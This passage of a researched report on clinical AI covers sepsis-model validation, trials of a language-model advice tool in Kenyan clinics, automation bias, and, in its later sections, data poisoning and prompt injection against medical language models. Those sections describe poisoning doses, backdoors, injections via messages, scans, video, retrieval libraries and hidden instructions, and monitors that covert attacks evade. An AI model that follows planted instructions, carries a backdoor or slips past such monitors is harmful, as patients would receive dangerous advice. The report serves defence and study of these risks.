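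Local revalidation repeats the whole test on recent patients. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run a model silently before launch and to budget for monitoring afterwards. It makes sense to repeat the test after a model update or a large change in laboratory practice, using the same definition of sepsis and scoring method each time. Otherwise, a change of definition could lower the AUROC from 0.94 to 0.85 and look like a decline in the model. Dutta and colleagues calculated performance each week for just over five months and found no drift.

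### When the alert changes the outcome

These checks rely on the record showing what would have happened to a patient without the alert. Once staff begin to act on alerts, the record no longer shows this, and the checks can overestimate or underestimate the model's performance.

Suppose the model flags 100 patients, of whom 20 would develop sepsis if nobody intervened. Prompt antibiotics after the alert prevent it in eight of them. The record shows no sepsis for those eight, so their alerts count as false alarms. The alert also leads doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for many of the other 80. Eight of these patients have organ trouble from some other cause, and with the new orders they meet the Sepsis-3 definition, so their alerts count as correct predictions. The recorded PPV is still 20%, but 16 of the 100 labels are wrong. If the number of prevented cases had differed from the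 number of mislabeled ones, the recorded PPV would have risen or fallen without any change in the model.

Retraining on such data can do further damage. If patients with a certain pattern of vital signs do well because the alert leads to early treatment, the retrained model may learn that the pattern is safe and stop flagging it.

The February study had this problem because version 2's alerts were live while the researchers collected their data. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the alerts may have prompted orders for cultures and antibiotics, and so inflated the model's measured accuracy. The bias could also favour version 2 over version 1, which was running silently. However, the researchers found that sepsis was no more common than before the switch, when the hospitals were already using version 1's alerts. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because prevented cases and extra labels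 can cancel out, as in the example above.

Data from a silent run avoid the problem, which is a strength of the studies by Dutta and Tuttle and their colleagues. After launch, a hospital can withhold some alerts at random, as MetroHealth did in its trial, and compare the two groups. Where withholding alerts seems unethical, it can compare patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it, who should be almost equally ill. Researchers used this second method to study Epic's Deterioration Index, where a high score prompted a nurse and a doctor to discuss the patient. Near the threshold, the discussion was associated with a reduction of 10.4 percentage points in the share of patients whose care had to be escalated. The method measures the effect only for patients near the threshold and needs many of them.

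Hospitals have the most freedom to run such tests before launch. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently side by side, but the four health systems already relied on the alerts for patient care and could not turn them off.

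## Language-model advice for clinicians in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who is not a doctor but has three years of academic training and a supervised internship. These officers often have no senior colleague to consult. Since February 2024 they have had access to AI Consult, a large language model built into the clinics' health record. Unlike Epic's sepsis model, which gives a number for one condition, AI Consult comments in words on whatever the officer has written, for any illness, so no AUROC can summarise how well it works. Researchers have instead asked doctors to grade its advice and the officers' decisions, and have followed up the patients.

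### How AI Consult works

The second version of the tool, from January 2025, uses GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model that Penda did not retrain. Fixed instructions steer the model towards Kenyan treatment guidelines and define how serious a problem must be for each level of alert (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*).

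The software automatically sends the record to the model, without the patient's identifiers, each time the officer finishes and leaves the field for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

- Green appears as a tick and means that the model has no concerns.
- Yellow appears as a bell, which the officer can open or leave.
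- Red opens a pop-up, which the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

Having acknowledged a red alert, the officer may still ignore it. The model costs about four US cents per patient.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. Njeri said she would have sent the child home without the alert. She finds the advice useful about half the time.

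Several early faults were in the timing and speed of the checks, not in the model's medical knowledge. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda first tried running the checks when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had usually explained the plan and was reluctant to take it back. In another early build, acknowledging one red alert set off a new check of a half-written note, which could produce another red alert. After launch, replies slowed because many officers were using the tool at once. Penda discovered this only by sending staff to watch officers at work, and then cut the average wait to under three seconds.

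Penda sets the alert threshold with written definitions and examples, whereas a hospital sets the sepsis model's threshold as a number. At first the model raised red alerts for too many gaps in patients' histories, so Penda rewrote the instructions to make them more lenient. A new model could produce a different alert rate from the same instructions, so Penda would need to check the rate again after any change of model. No device regulator requires this check, because Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board decided that the tool fell outside its scope.

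### The 2025 study of clinical errors

Penda and OpenAI evaluated the tool together from 30 January to 18 April 2025. At 15 clinics, Penda randomly gave half the officers access to it. For the other half, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, although the two groups in their table add up to 39,579.

OpenAI selected 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, to grade a random sample of 5,666 visits. The doctors read each record without knowing whether the officer had the tool, and scored four parts of the visit from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. These are the results from 1 March onwards, after an introductory month:

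| | Relative fall in errors | 95% interval | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% | 11.3 |
| Tests | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% | 13.9 |

Two doctors graded 1,387 of the visits, and they often disagreed about whether an error had occurred. Their agreement was 0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This does not invalidate the comparison, because random disagreement tends to hide a difference between two groups rather than create one.

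A bias that favours the tool would be more serious, and it could come from the notes. By the end of the study, officers with the tool typically wrote about 600 characters per visit, while those without it wrote about 490. A fuller note can earn a better grade even if the patient receives the same care. When language models did the grading, the reduction in treatment errors rose to between 19% and 22%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because the officers had been writing for a language model. OpenAI also funded the study and took part in the analysis.

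Installing the tool was not enough to change what officers did. In the introductory month, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, and the interval included no effect. Officers who could see the red alerts left them unresolved almost as often as officers who could not. Penda then appointed a champion at each clinic, coached officers individually and showed them how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20% among officers who could see the alerts, and stayed at about 40% in the other group.

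Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, but only about 39% answered. Of those treated by officers with the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those treated by officers without it. Chance could easily explain this difference.

### The 2026 randomised trial

Agweyu and colleagues ran a larger test of whether patients did better. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics, 52 to use the tool and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The trial was cluster-randomised, meaning that all of an officer's patients were in the same group. If patients had been assigned individually, officers could have applied what they learned from the tool to patients in the comparison group.

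Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14. Six Kenyan family doctors, who did not know which officers had the tool, then decided which cases were treatment failures. Failures included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned moves to higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or a death.

The main analysis covered 9,347 patients. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The crude odds ratio for failure was about 1.08, slightly against the tool. After adjustment for clinic and officer, it was 0.77, in the tool's favour, but the 95% interval of 0.55 to 1.08 includes 1 (no difference), so the trial does not show a benefit.

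The most likely reason for the reversal is that the two groups drew their patients from the clinics in different proportions. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and only 401 to the other group, while Pipeline supplied 90 to the group with the tool and 585 to the other. If failure is more common at Zimmerman for reasons unrelated to the tool, the group with the tool will look worse. The example below uses the real patient numbers from these two clinics with invented failure rates, and assumes that the tool prevents a quarter of failures at both.

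| | Zimmerman | Pipeline | Both clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 3% of 1,088 | 0.75% of 90 | 2.8% of 1,178 |
| Without the tool | 4% of 401 | 1% of 585 | 2.2% of 986 |

The tool helps at each clinic but looks harmful in the combined figures. Adjustment corrects for this by comparing patients within the same clinic. It also accounts for differences between officers, some of whom will have more failures than others whichever group they are in.

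The adjusted result is the better guide, but it depends on a statistical model and is easy to overstate. Michigan Public reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant. The 23% is a reduction in the adjusted odds of failure, but the number of failures was higher with the tool. Agweyu and colleagues estimate the effect as five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

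The trial was too small to show whether a difference of that size was real. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which few changes to primary care achieve. With the same assumptions about clustering and patients lost to follow-up, a trial would need more than 40,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 0.77. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

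### Safety when serious events are rare

The trial paper's abstract and a press release, NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), both describe the tool as "safe". The trial had 33 serious adverse events (27 hospital admissions and six deaths), and independent reviewers attributed none to the tool. Fourteen patients in the group with the tool and 17 in the group without it died or were admitted to hospital. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but its interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the data are compatible with anything from a large reduction in the odds of these events to almost twice the odds.

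If an event does not occur in *n* patients, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper 95% confidence limit on its true rate at about 3/*n*. No harm was attributed to the tool in 4,693 patients, so the upper limit is about one in 1,560. Penda handles some 400,000 visits a year, so the trial cannot rule out up to about 250 serious harms a year if every officer uses the tool. This figure is an upper limit, not an estimate, and it assumes that the reviewers would have recognised any harm the tool caused. Agweyu and colleagues warn against reading the lack of a difference as proof of equal safety.

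They also had the panel of family doctors review 1,000 red alerts. The panel rated 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Because it covered only red alerts, this review could not detect false reassurance, which occurs when the model shows green beside a mistake. In the 2025 study, graders still found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the model's final rating of the diagnosis was green, and a treatment error in 33.6% of visits where its final rating of the treatment was green. Given how often the graders disagreed, some of those errors are debatable, but an officer should not treat a green tick as confirmation.

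The software also has to display advice reliably. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died during the introductory month of the 2025 study. The model had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and rechecking the child's breathing. At that stage, red alerts did not appear reliably and the software did not record acknowledgements, so nobody knows whether the officer saw them.

### Why fewer errors may not mean fewer bad outcomes

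The trial confirmed that the tool improves officers' records. In a review of 2,000 visits, officers with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and an appropriate treatment plan. But the trial did not show a clear reduction in treatment failure.

Most errors that graders find do not lead to a treatment failure within two weeks. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that officers without the tool made a treatment error in about 57% of visits, but treatment failed in only about 2% of the trial's patients. Many primary care patients have infections that clear up whatever the officer prescribes. Even if treatment errors caused every failure, and failures fell in proportion to errors, a 12.7% reduction in treatment errors would lower the failure rate only from 2.0% to about 1.75%, a difference too small for the trial to have detected.

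The relationship may also be weaker than proportional. An officer can resolve an alert by adding a missing detail to the notes, which improves the grade without changing the treatment. The trial found no clear difference in correct antibiotic use, malaria prescribing or new diagnoses of high blood pressure. But spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the model costs to run.

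Finally, the outcome measures miss some harms. An unnecessary antibiotic contributes to drug resistance, and untreated high blood pressure causes damage over years, but neither is likely to cause a treatment failure within 14 days. Patients may even be less likely to go elsewhere after poor care. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines looked for care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones, perhaps because patients had come to the clinic expecting medicine. Error ratings are still useful for finding out what a tool changes, but they cannot replace counting patient outcomes.

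### Harmful advice from the first version

The first version of AI Consult gave advice only when the officer pressed a button. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a review by 30 Kenyan doctors of 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which officers had asked for the tool's longest form of advice. The doctors judged 99% of the responses consistent with local guidelines. In 3.4% the model had made something up or misread the record. In one case it read "FGC", an abbreviation for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision".

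The doctors found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), most often an unsuitable medicine, and considered 37 of them major. In 67 of the 115 (58%), the officer's final record included some or all of the harmful advice. The tool reduced an existing risk in 118 visits, which the researchers put at 22% of the cases where it gave beneficial advice. They concluded that officers were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on good advice.

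The percentages are weaker support for that conclusion than they appear. The 22% appears to come from dividing 118 by the 547 visits whose original notes contained a safety concern, so the two percentages measure different things. When the researchers audited the major cases, they also found that the model had mostly endorsed a mistake the officer had already written down. An officer who leaves such a mistake in place seems to have adopted harmful advice, even though they have only kept their original decision. The model still failed as a safety check in those cases. Follow-up found no patients injured by the harmful advice.

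The officers' feedback did not reveal these problems. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, studied the same version from February to October 2024. Officers rated 31% of its responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. A clinic that relied on such ratings to detect failures would have found almost none, although trained reviewers found harmful advice in about one visit in 13.

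### When clinicians receive wrong advice

Developers often argue that a tool like this is safe because a clinician reviews its advice, and American device law also gives weight to independent review. This argument depends on clinicians being able to recognise bad advice. Researchers have tested whether they can by planting errors in the advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 doctors in the trial had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM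 Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Doctors in the error-free group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those in the group given some flawed advice scored 73.3%. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had error-free advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the flawed advice lowered the share of correct diagnoses by about 29 percentage points in the cases it affected. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors given flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

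In an earlier mammogram experiment, experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong advice. As the review *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

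People also seem to be poor judges of whether advice has helped them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a 2026 study of 185 medical students, found that diagnostic accuracy improved for 65 students after they used AI and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same did, so they knew it had changed their answers but apparently not whether it had improved them.

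The experiments probably exaggerate how often this happens in a clinic. In Pakistan, nobody's health depended on the answers, and half of the affected doctors' cases contained wrong advice, compared with about 8% of visits in the Kenyan safety study. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real patients in which researchers could do little better than guess from doctors' notes whether a chatbot had assisted the consultation. They took this as evidence that the doctors had not copied its assessments. But the researchers did not plant errors, so the result does not show what the doctors would have done with a wrong assessment. A low error rate may make a rare mistake harder to catch, because a clinician who has seen many good recommendations has less reason to check the next one. An attacker who corrupted the model could exploit that trust.

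Penda's officers more often made the opposite mistake, dismissing good advice. In the review of 1,000 red alerts, they followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their response clinically justified in only 28.4%. Clinician review can therefore fail through accepting bad advice or dismissing good advice, and a safety case that relies on it needs measurements of both errors.

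### Loss of skill

A clinician can catch a model's mistakes only if they could have managed the case alone, so a tool that weakens clinicians' skills also weakens the check on its own output. The Kenyan trial's researchers raise this concern and cite a 2025 observational study by Budzyń and colleagues, which compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The fall is large enough to matter, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as a change in patients or workload.

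Results from Penda suggest that officers can also learn from a tool. Among officers who could see the alerts, the share of visits in which the model's first response to any part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35% over the 2025 study. In the other group, it stayed between 45% and 50%. Because the first response comes before the officer has had advice on that part of the record, Korom and colleagues argue that officers had learned to avoid common mistakes.

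The officers may have learned partly how to write notes that trigger fewer alerts. They also still had the tool, so the result does not show how they would perform without it. The Polish study did measure performance without the tool, though for a different skill and over a longer period. Obong'o and colleagues did not examine dependence at Penda, and they note that little research exists on what happens when a clinic withdraws such a tool. Penda could test this by switching off the alerts for randomly chosen officers for a few weeks and grading their visits, since the software can already run silently.

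### Interface design and training

Supporters of these tools reply that both kinds of mistake depend on how a clinic introduces the software. Penda's history partly supports this. When officers had to press a button to use the tool, they used it in 47% of visits after eight months, and some skipped it when they felt confident, which is when a mistake is most likely to go unchecked. The second version checks every visit automatically and gives feedback after the officer has written something down, so the officer has to form a view before seeing the model's output. Coaching then halved the rate of unresolved red alerts. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also reports signs of overreliance, but cites work suggesting that doctors benefit more from language models when they have had training or when the tool is part of a collaborative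 workflow.

The evidence that design or training stops people from accepting wrong advice is weaker. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still did worse with flawed recommendations. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations from the model do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

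Penda's coaching also shows how hard it is to discourage officers from ignoring good advice without encouraging them to follow bad advice. Managers ranked officers by how rarely they left a red alert unresolved. Officers could improve that score most easily by following the model's advice, including in the 4% of red alerts where the panel judged it unsafe or inappropriate. A fairer score would credit officers for rejecting bad advice, but Penda would need doctors to review a sample of alerts regularly to identify it.

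## Data poisoning and prompt injection against medical language models

Clinicians who follow a model's accidental errors will probably also follow errors that an attacker causes deliberately. The two main methods of attack are data poisoning, which plants false material in the text a model learns from, and prompt injection, which plants instructions in the text a trained model reads. A poisoned model can mislead everyone who uses it until its developer replaces it, while an injection affects only the conversations or records that contain the planted text.

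### Misinformation in training data

Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it copied from the web. In January 2025, Alber and colleagues at New York University published an experiment in *Nature Medicine* on how little false text it takes to spoil a model's medical answers. They used the Pile, a public collection that many developers have trained models on. According to TechSpot, they chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. These topics came up more than 14 million times, in about 4.5% of the Pile's documents. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write plausible but false articles, and replaced 0.5% or 1% of the text on the targeted topics with them. They trained models on the altered collections and compared them with models trained on the original.

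The poisoned models produced more misinformation on the targeted topics and more harmful text on other medical subjects. The researchers then poisoned a smaller share of the data. Replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (words or parts of words), or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%, according to the study's results as quoted by Tangermann in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*. The 2,000 false articles cost US$5 to generate. TechSpot reports that over 7% of the model's answers contained errors at this level of poisoning, though an unpoisoned model makes errors too.

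The evidence for an effect at the lowest dose is modest. Carew, a physician who summarised the study for other doctors, gives a p-value of 0.038, so a difference this large would turn up about once in 26 tries if the poison did nothing. The researchers also used only one training collection. An NYU Langone article describes false text going into GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, but the researchers poisoned only models they had trained themselves. For the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, they calculated that an attack would take 40,000 articles costing under US$100 in total.

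The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks. These benchmarks consist mostly of exam questions from across medicine, but the poisoning targeted only a few topics. If three of 1,000 questions are about vaccines, getting all three wrong lowers a model's score by at most 0.3 percentage points, which looks like noise. A model may also pick the right option from a list and still write something harmful in reply to an open question. A hospital would have to read free-text answers on the poisoned topics to find this kind of damage, and it doesn't know which topics the attacker chose.

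### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Rewording the model's instructions and training it further did not remove the effect of the poisoning, so Alber and colleagues tried screening its answers. They used a biomedical knowledge graph, which is a database of accepted relationships, such as which drugs treat which diseases. Their software identifies the medical terms in an answer and the relationship the answer asserts between them, then flags the passage if it can't find that relationship in the graph.

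NYU Langone reports that this check caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation. The paper also gives an F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV, of 85.7%. The two figures imply that about 80% of the flagged passages were harmful. This PPV would be lower in a clinic where harmful answers are rarer, for the same reason that sepsis alerts are so often false.

The check works with any language model and runs on ordinary computers. Poisoned training text cannot alter it, since the graph is separate from the model. But somebody has to keep the graph current, or the check will flag new treatments as misinformation. The check also misses harmful omissions, such as a summary that leaves out a tumour, because there is nothing to look up.

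### How many documents an attacker needs

A dose expressed as a percentage can overstate how many poisoned documents an attack on a larger training collection needs. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They found that 250 poisoned documents compromised models of every size, although the largest had more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The attacks planted backdoors, which make a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. Shifting a model's everyday answers about vaccines is a different task and may need more documents, so the estimate of 40,000 articles for LLaMA 2 could still be about right. Even so, developers can't rely on the volume of their training data for protection.

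*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, a 2026 review, estimates that 100 to 500 poisoned samples are enough to compromise a health care AI system. It describes a hypothetical insider who adds 250 altered images to a training set of a million, causing the model to miss early lung cancers in certain demographic groups. In this scenario, nobody finds the cause for years because the errors resemble existing disparities in care. Insiders have tampered with real models, including at the hedge fund Two Sigma.

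An outsider who wants to poison a model must first get malicious text into its training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines one way to do this, which is to add content to other people's web pages. That text can affect a model only if it survives both web crawling and the developer's filtering.

### Injection in medical chat

Prompt injection requires no access to training. *What the model knows but does not say* (Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues, 2026) explains that a language model takes in both instructions and data as text and has no formal way to tell them apart.

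Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated conversations in which an attacker could alter a patient's message before the model received it. They wrote 12 scenarios, each with a useless or dangerous treatment as the target, such as thalidomide for nausea in pregnancy. They ran each scenario three times with the attack and three times without it on each of three small commercial models, making 216 dialogues. The models recommended the target in 102 of 108 attacked dialogues (94.4%) and in four of 108 controls. In 75 of the attacked dialogues, the model still gave the bad advice two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety.

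Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts, while GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite recommended it every time. In October 2025, the researchers tried a refined attack with the same drug on the leading models at the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended it in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four of five. Five runs is a very small sample, and five successes out of five would also be compatible with a true success rate of about 50%. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models.

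In that second test, the attacker had malicious code running in the patient's browser. That code could probably rewrite the answer on the screen as well as the question, so the attacker would not need to fool the model. Text planted in a referral letter or a guideline is a more distinctive threat, because the attacker does not need to control the patient's computer or the hospital's.

Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *MPIB*, tested 13 openly available models with prompt injections placed either in the user's question or in a document the system had retrieved. Across the models, 64.2% to 98.5% of answers were severely harmful when the attack was in the question, compared with 1.6% to 64.1% when it was in the document. Extra medical training gave no reliable protection, and Meditron, a model trained on medical text, was among the worst in both tests.

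These percentages are probably too high. Another language model graded the answers, and the researchers counted an answer as unsafe if their software could not read its grade, which happened in about 27% of gradings. Unreadable grades must have been rare where the harm rate was only a few per cent, as it was for some models with retrieved documents, so they may explain part of the gap between the two positions. Simple defences, such as having a small model clean up the question first, helped only some models. The lowest rate of severe harm from attacks in the question was 50.7% for any combination.

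### Injection in scans and surgical video

Some models read images as well as text, and attackers can plant text in an image. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who could alter an image or the accompanying request before the model processed it. Hospitals often receive scans from outside clinics, sometimes on unprotected discs. The researchers used 18 images of confirmed cancers, including scans, endoscopy pictures and tissue slides, to measure how often four models failed to report the lesion.

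| Model | Lesions missed without attack | Lesions missed with attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Alterations that were hard for a person to see were less effective against the two Claude models but worked about as well as obvious ones against the other two. Asking the model to behave ethically reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but had little effect on the others. Adding a second copy of the model as a supervisor did not solve the problem. Even without an attack, none of these models was good enough to diagnose cancer unaided (middle column).

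*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 100 video clips, with an attacker who could reach the connection between the surgical camera and the model. Accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate model, fell from 80% to 50% when the attack lasted the whole clip, but only to 71–73% when it was brief. GPT-o4-mini-high fell from 65% to 24% under the longer attack. Models both overlooked real bleeding and reported bleeding where there was none. On clips with no bleeding, Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy dropped from 70% to 3%.

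Each task had only about ten clips, so the exact figures could easily change with a larger sample. A surgeon would see heavy bleeding without software, so false reassurance seems more dangerous in a task such as counting gauze sponges, where a wrong count can leave one inside the patient.

### Poisoned reference material

Many medical systems look up reference material before they answer (retrieval-augmented generation). An attacker who can add to that library can mislead a model without retraining it. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports tests of such attacks on several models. On one set of tissue images, GPT-4o classified 12% correctly without a library, 70% with a clean one and about 39% with a poisoned one. A hospital that compared the system with and without the poisoned library would still see a large improvement, and might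 not suspect an attack.

Developers have also built systems in which several models discuss a case, hoping they will correct one another. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, added one misleading passage to each patient's record and counted how often a correct decision changed to the attacker's choice. With Llama models, the attack succeeded in 60.9% of cases against a team and 52.2% against a single model. With Qwen, one type of team resisted the attack slightly better than a single model and another clearly better, but the attack still succeeded in about a fifth of cases. Discussion helps little here because every model in the team reads the same altered record, so none has clean information with which to correct the others.

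### Detecting injected text

Most defences look for text that gives the model an instruction. Sakib and colleagues found that these defences often miss a note that reads like a colleague's opinion. A false note citing expert consensus still succeeded in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama, even with the best existing defence against it. When the researchers showed a misled model the same note separately and asked whether the patient's findings supported it, the model rejected it 84–89% of the time.

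They based a defence on this. A language model first separates the record into findings, such as symptoms and test results, and judgments, such as diagnoses and recommendations. If any judgment supports the system's decision, a second check compares each judgment with the findings alone. The software deletes the judgments that fail, and the system decides again. The attack success rate fell to 4–7% on multiple-choice questions, and accuracy without an attack stayed within 0.4 percentage points of its original level. With free-text answers, where harm is harder to define, the share of harmful answers fell from 27–33% to 12–20%.

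The method depends on the findings being true. If an attacker plants a false test result, the check may accept a judgment based on it. Models also tend to accept false details when no attacker is involved. Hauke and colleagues cite work in which models elaborated on fabricated clinical details in 50–82% of cases. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that researchers tested nine models on more than a million prompts and found that the models could repeat false claims from realistic hospital notes.

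Hauke and colleagues instead examined the model's internal numerical state, using software that translates it into plain English. A separate language model then judged the translation without seeing the patient's record. In one attack, the planted text made Gemma 3, an open Google model, leave disease out of its summaries of hospital letters. The judge detected this in 49 of 50 cases from the translated internal state and in two of 50 from the summary. Two physicians who read such answers also flagged almost none of them, since a summary that omits something looks ordinary.

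The method failed against a more covert attack. The attack made Gemma recommend a particular blood pressure drug in all 50 text cases, and the judge caught seven from the model's internal state and none from its answers. With Llama 3.3, the method flagged attacked records no more often than clean ones. The method also requires access to the model's internal state, which a hospital that rents a closed model over the internet usually doesn't have.

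False alarms would also limit the judge's use as a monitor. It flagged one of 50 clean letters in the omission test. If that 2% rate held in use and one record in 1,000 contained an attack, a monitor with 98% sensitivity would raise about 20 false alarms for every real one.

### Whether doctors notice

The clinician is the last safeguard if software misses an attack. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, tested this safeguard with 225 physicians, who worked on anonymised cases from their own field, neurocritical care. Each physician used the same model under two sets of hidden instructions, one steering towards correct options and the other towards harmful ones. Under the harmful instructions, the physicians' rate of harmful decisions rose from 2% to 49%, and their rate of correct decisions fell from 83% to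 25%.

Clinical experience gave no clear protection. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the adversarial version, 141 reported nothing unusual about it, and only two physicians in the whole study suspected systematic steering. The attacker controlled the model's standing instructions, which most outsiders could not do, and no real patient was at risk. The result is still worrying for any hospital that relies on doctors to catch a corrupted model, because these doctors were receiving advice in their own specialty.

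### Known incidents and the Change Healthcare attack

All of these results come from experiments. There appears to be no public record of anyone harming a patient by poisoning a deployed clinical language model or injecting text into one. In February, Karolinska Institutet (2026) published an interview about a paper in which its researchers describe attackers staging medical visits so that an AI note-taker writes false histories into the record, and later models learn from them. The researchers stressed that the scenario was hypothetical.

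The closest known case is a weakness that researchers found before any reported attack. The security company HiddenLayer (2026) examined an AI note-taking assistant after an employee saw a doctor using it. Within two hours, its team found a serious chain of flaws that included prompt injection. The product documented visits for more than two million patients a week. HiddenLayer sells protection against such attacks and has an interest in publicising them, but its account shows that the weakness exists outside laboratories.

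The lack of known attacks is only weak evidence that none has happened, because poisoned models pass benchmarks and a manipulated answer can look normal. Ransomware victims, by contrast, know they have been attacked, because criminals encrypt their data and demand payment to restore it.

The worst American example is the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth Group subsidiary that processes claims and payments for much of the health system. UnitedHealth's chief executive told the Senate that criminals had used stolen credentials on 12 February to enter a remote-access portal that did not require multi-factor authentication. They copied data and, nine days later, encrypted the company's systems. UnitedHealth paid a US$22 million ransom. The breach affected about 190 million people, more than half the country's population. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000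 hospitals that March, 74% reported a direct effect on patient care, such as delays in authorising treatment, and 94% reported financial harm.

On present evidence, a hospital with a limited security budget should deal with stolen passwords, backups and dependence on a single supplier before it buys a specialised defence for its language model. Criminals who want money can already use ransomware, a proven method, and have little reason to corrupt a model quietly, but someone who wants to promote a drug might have a reason to.

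### Security duties for device makers

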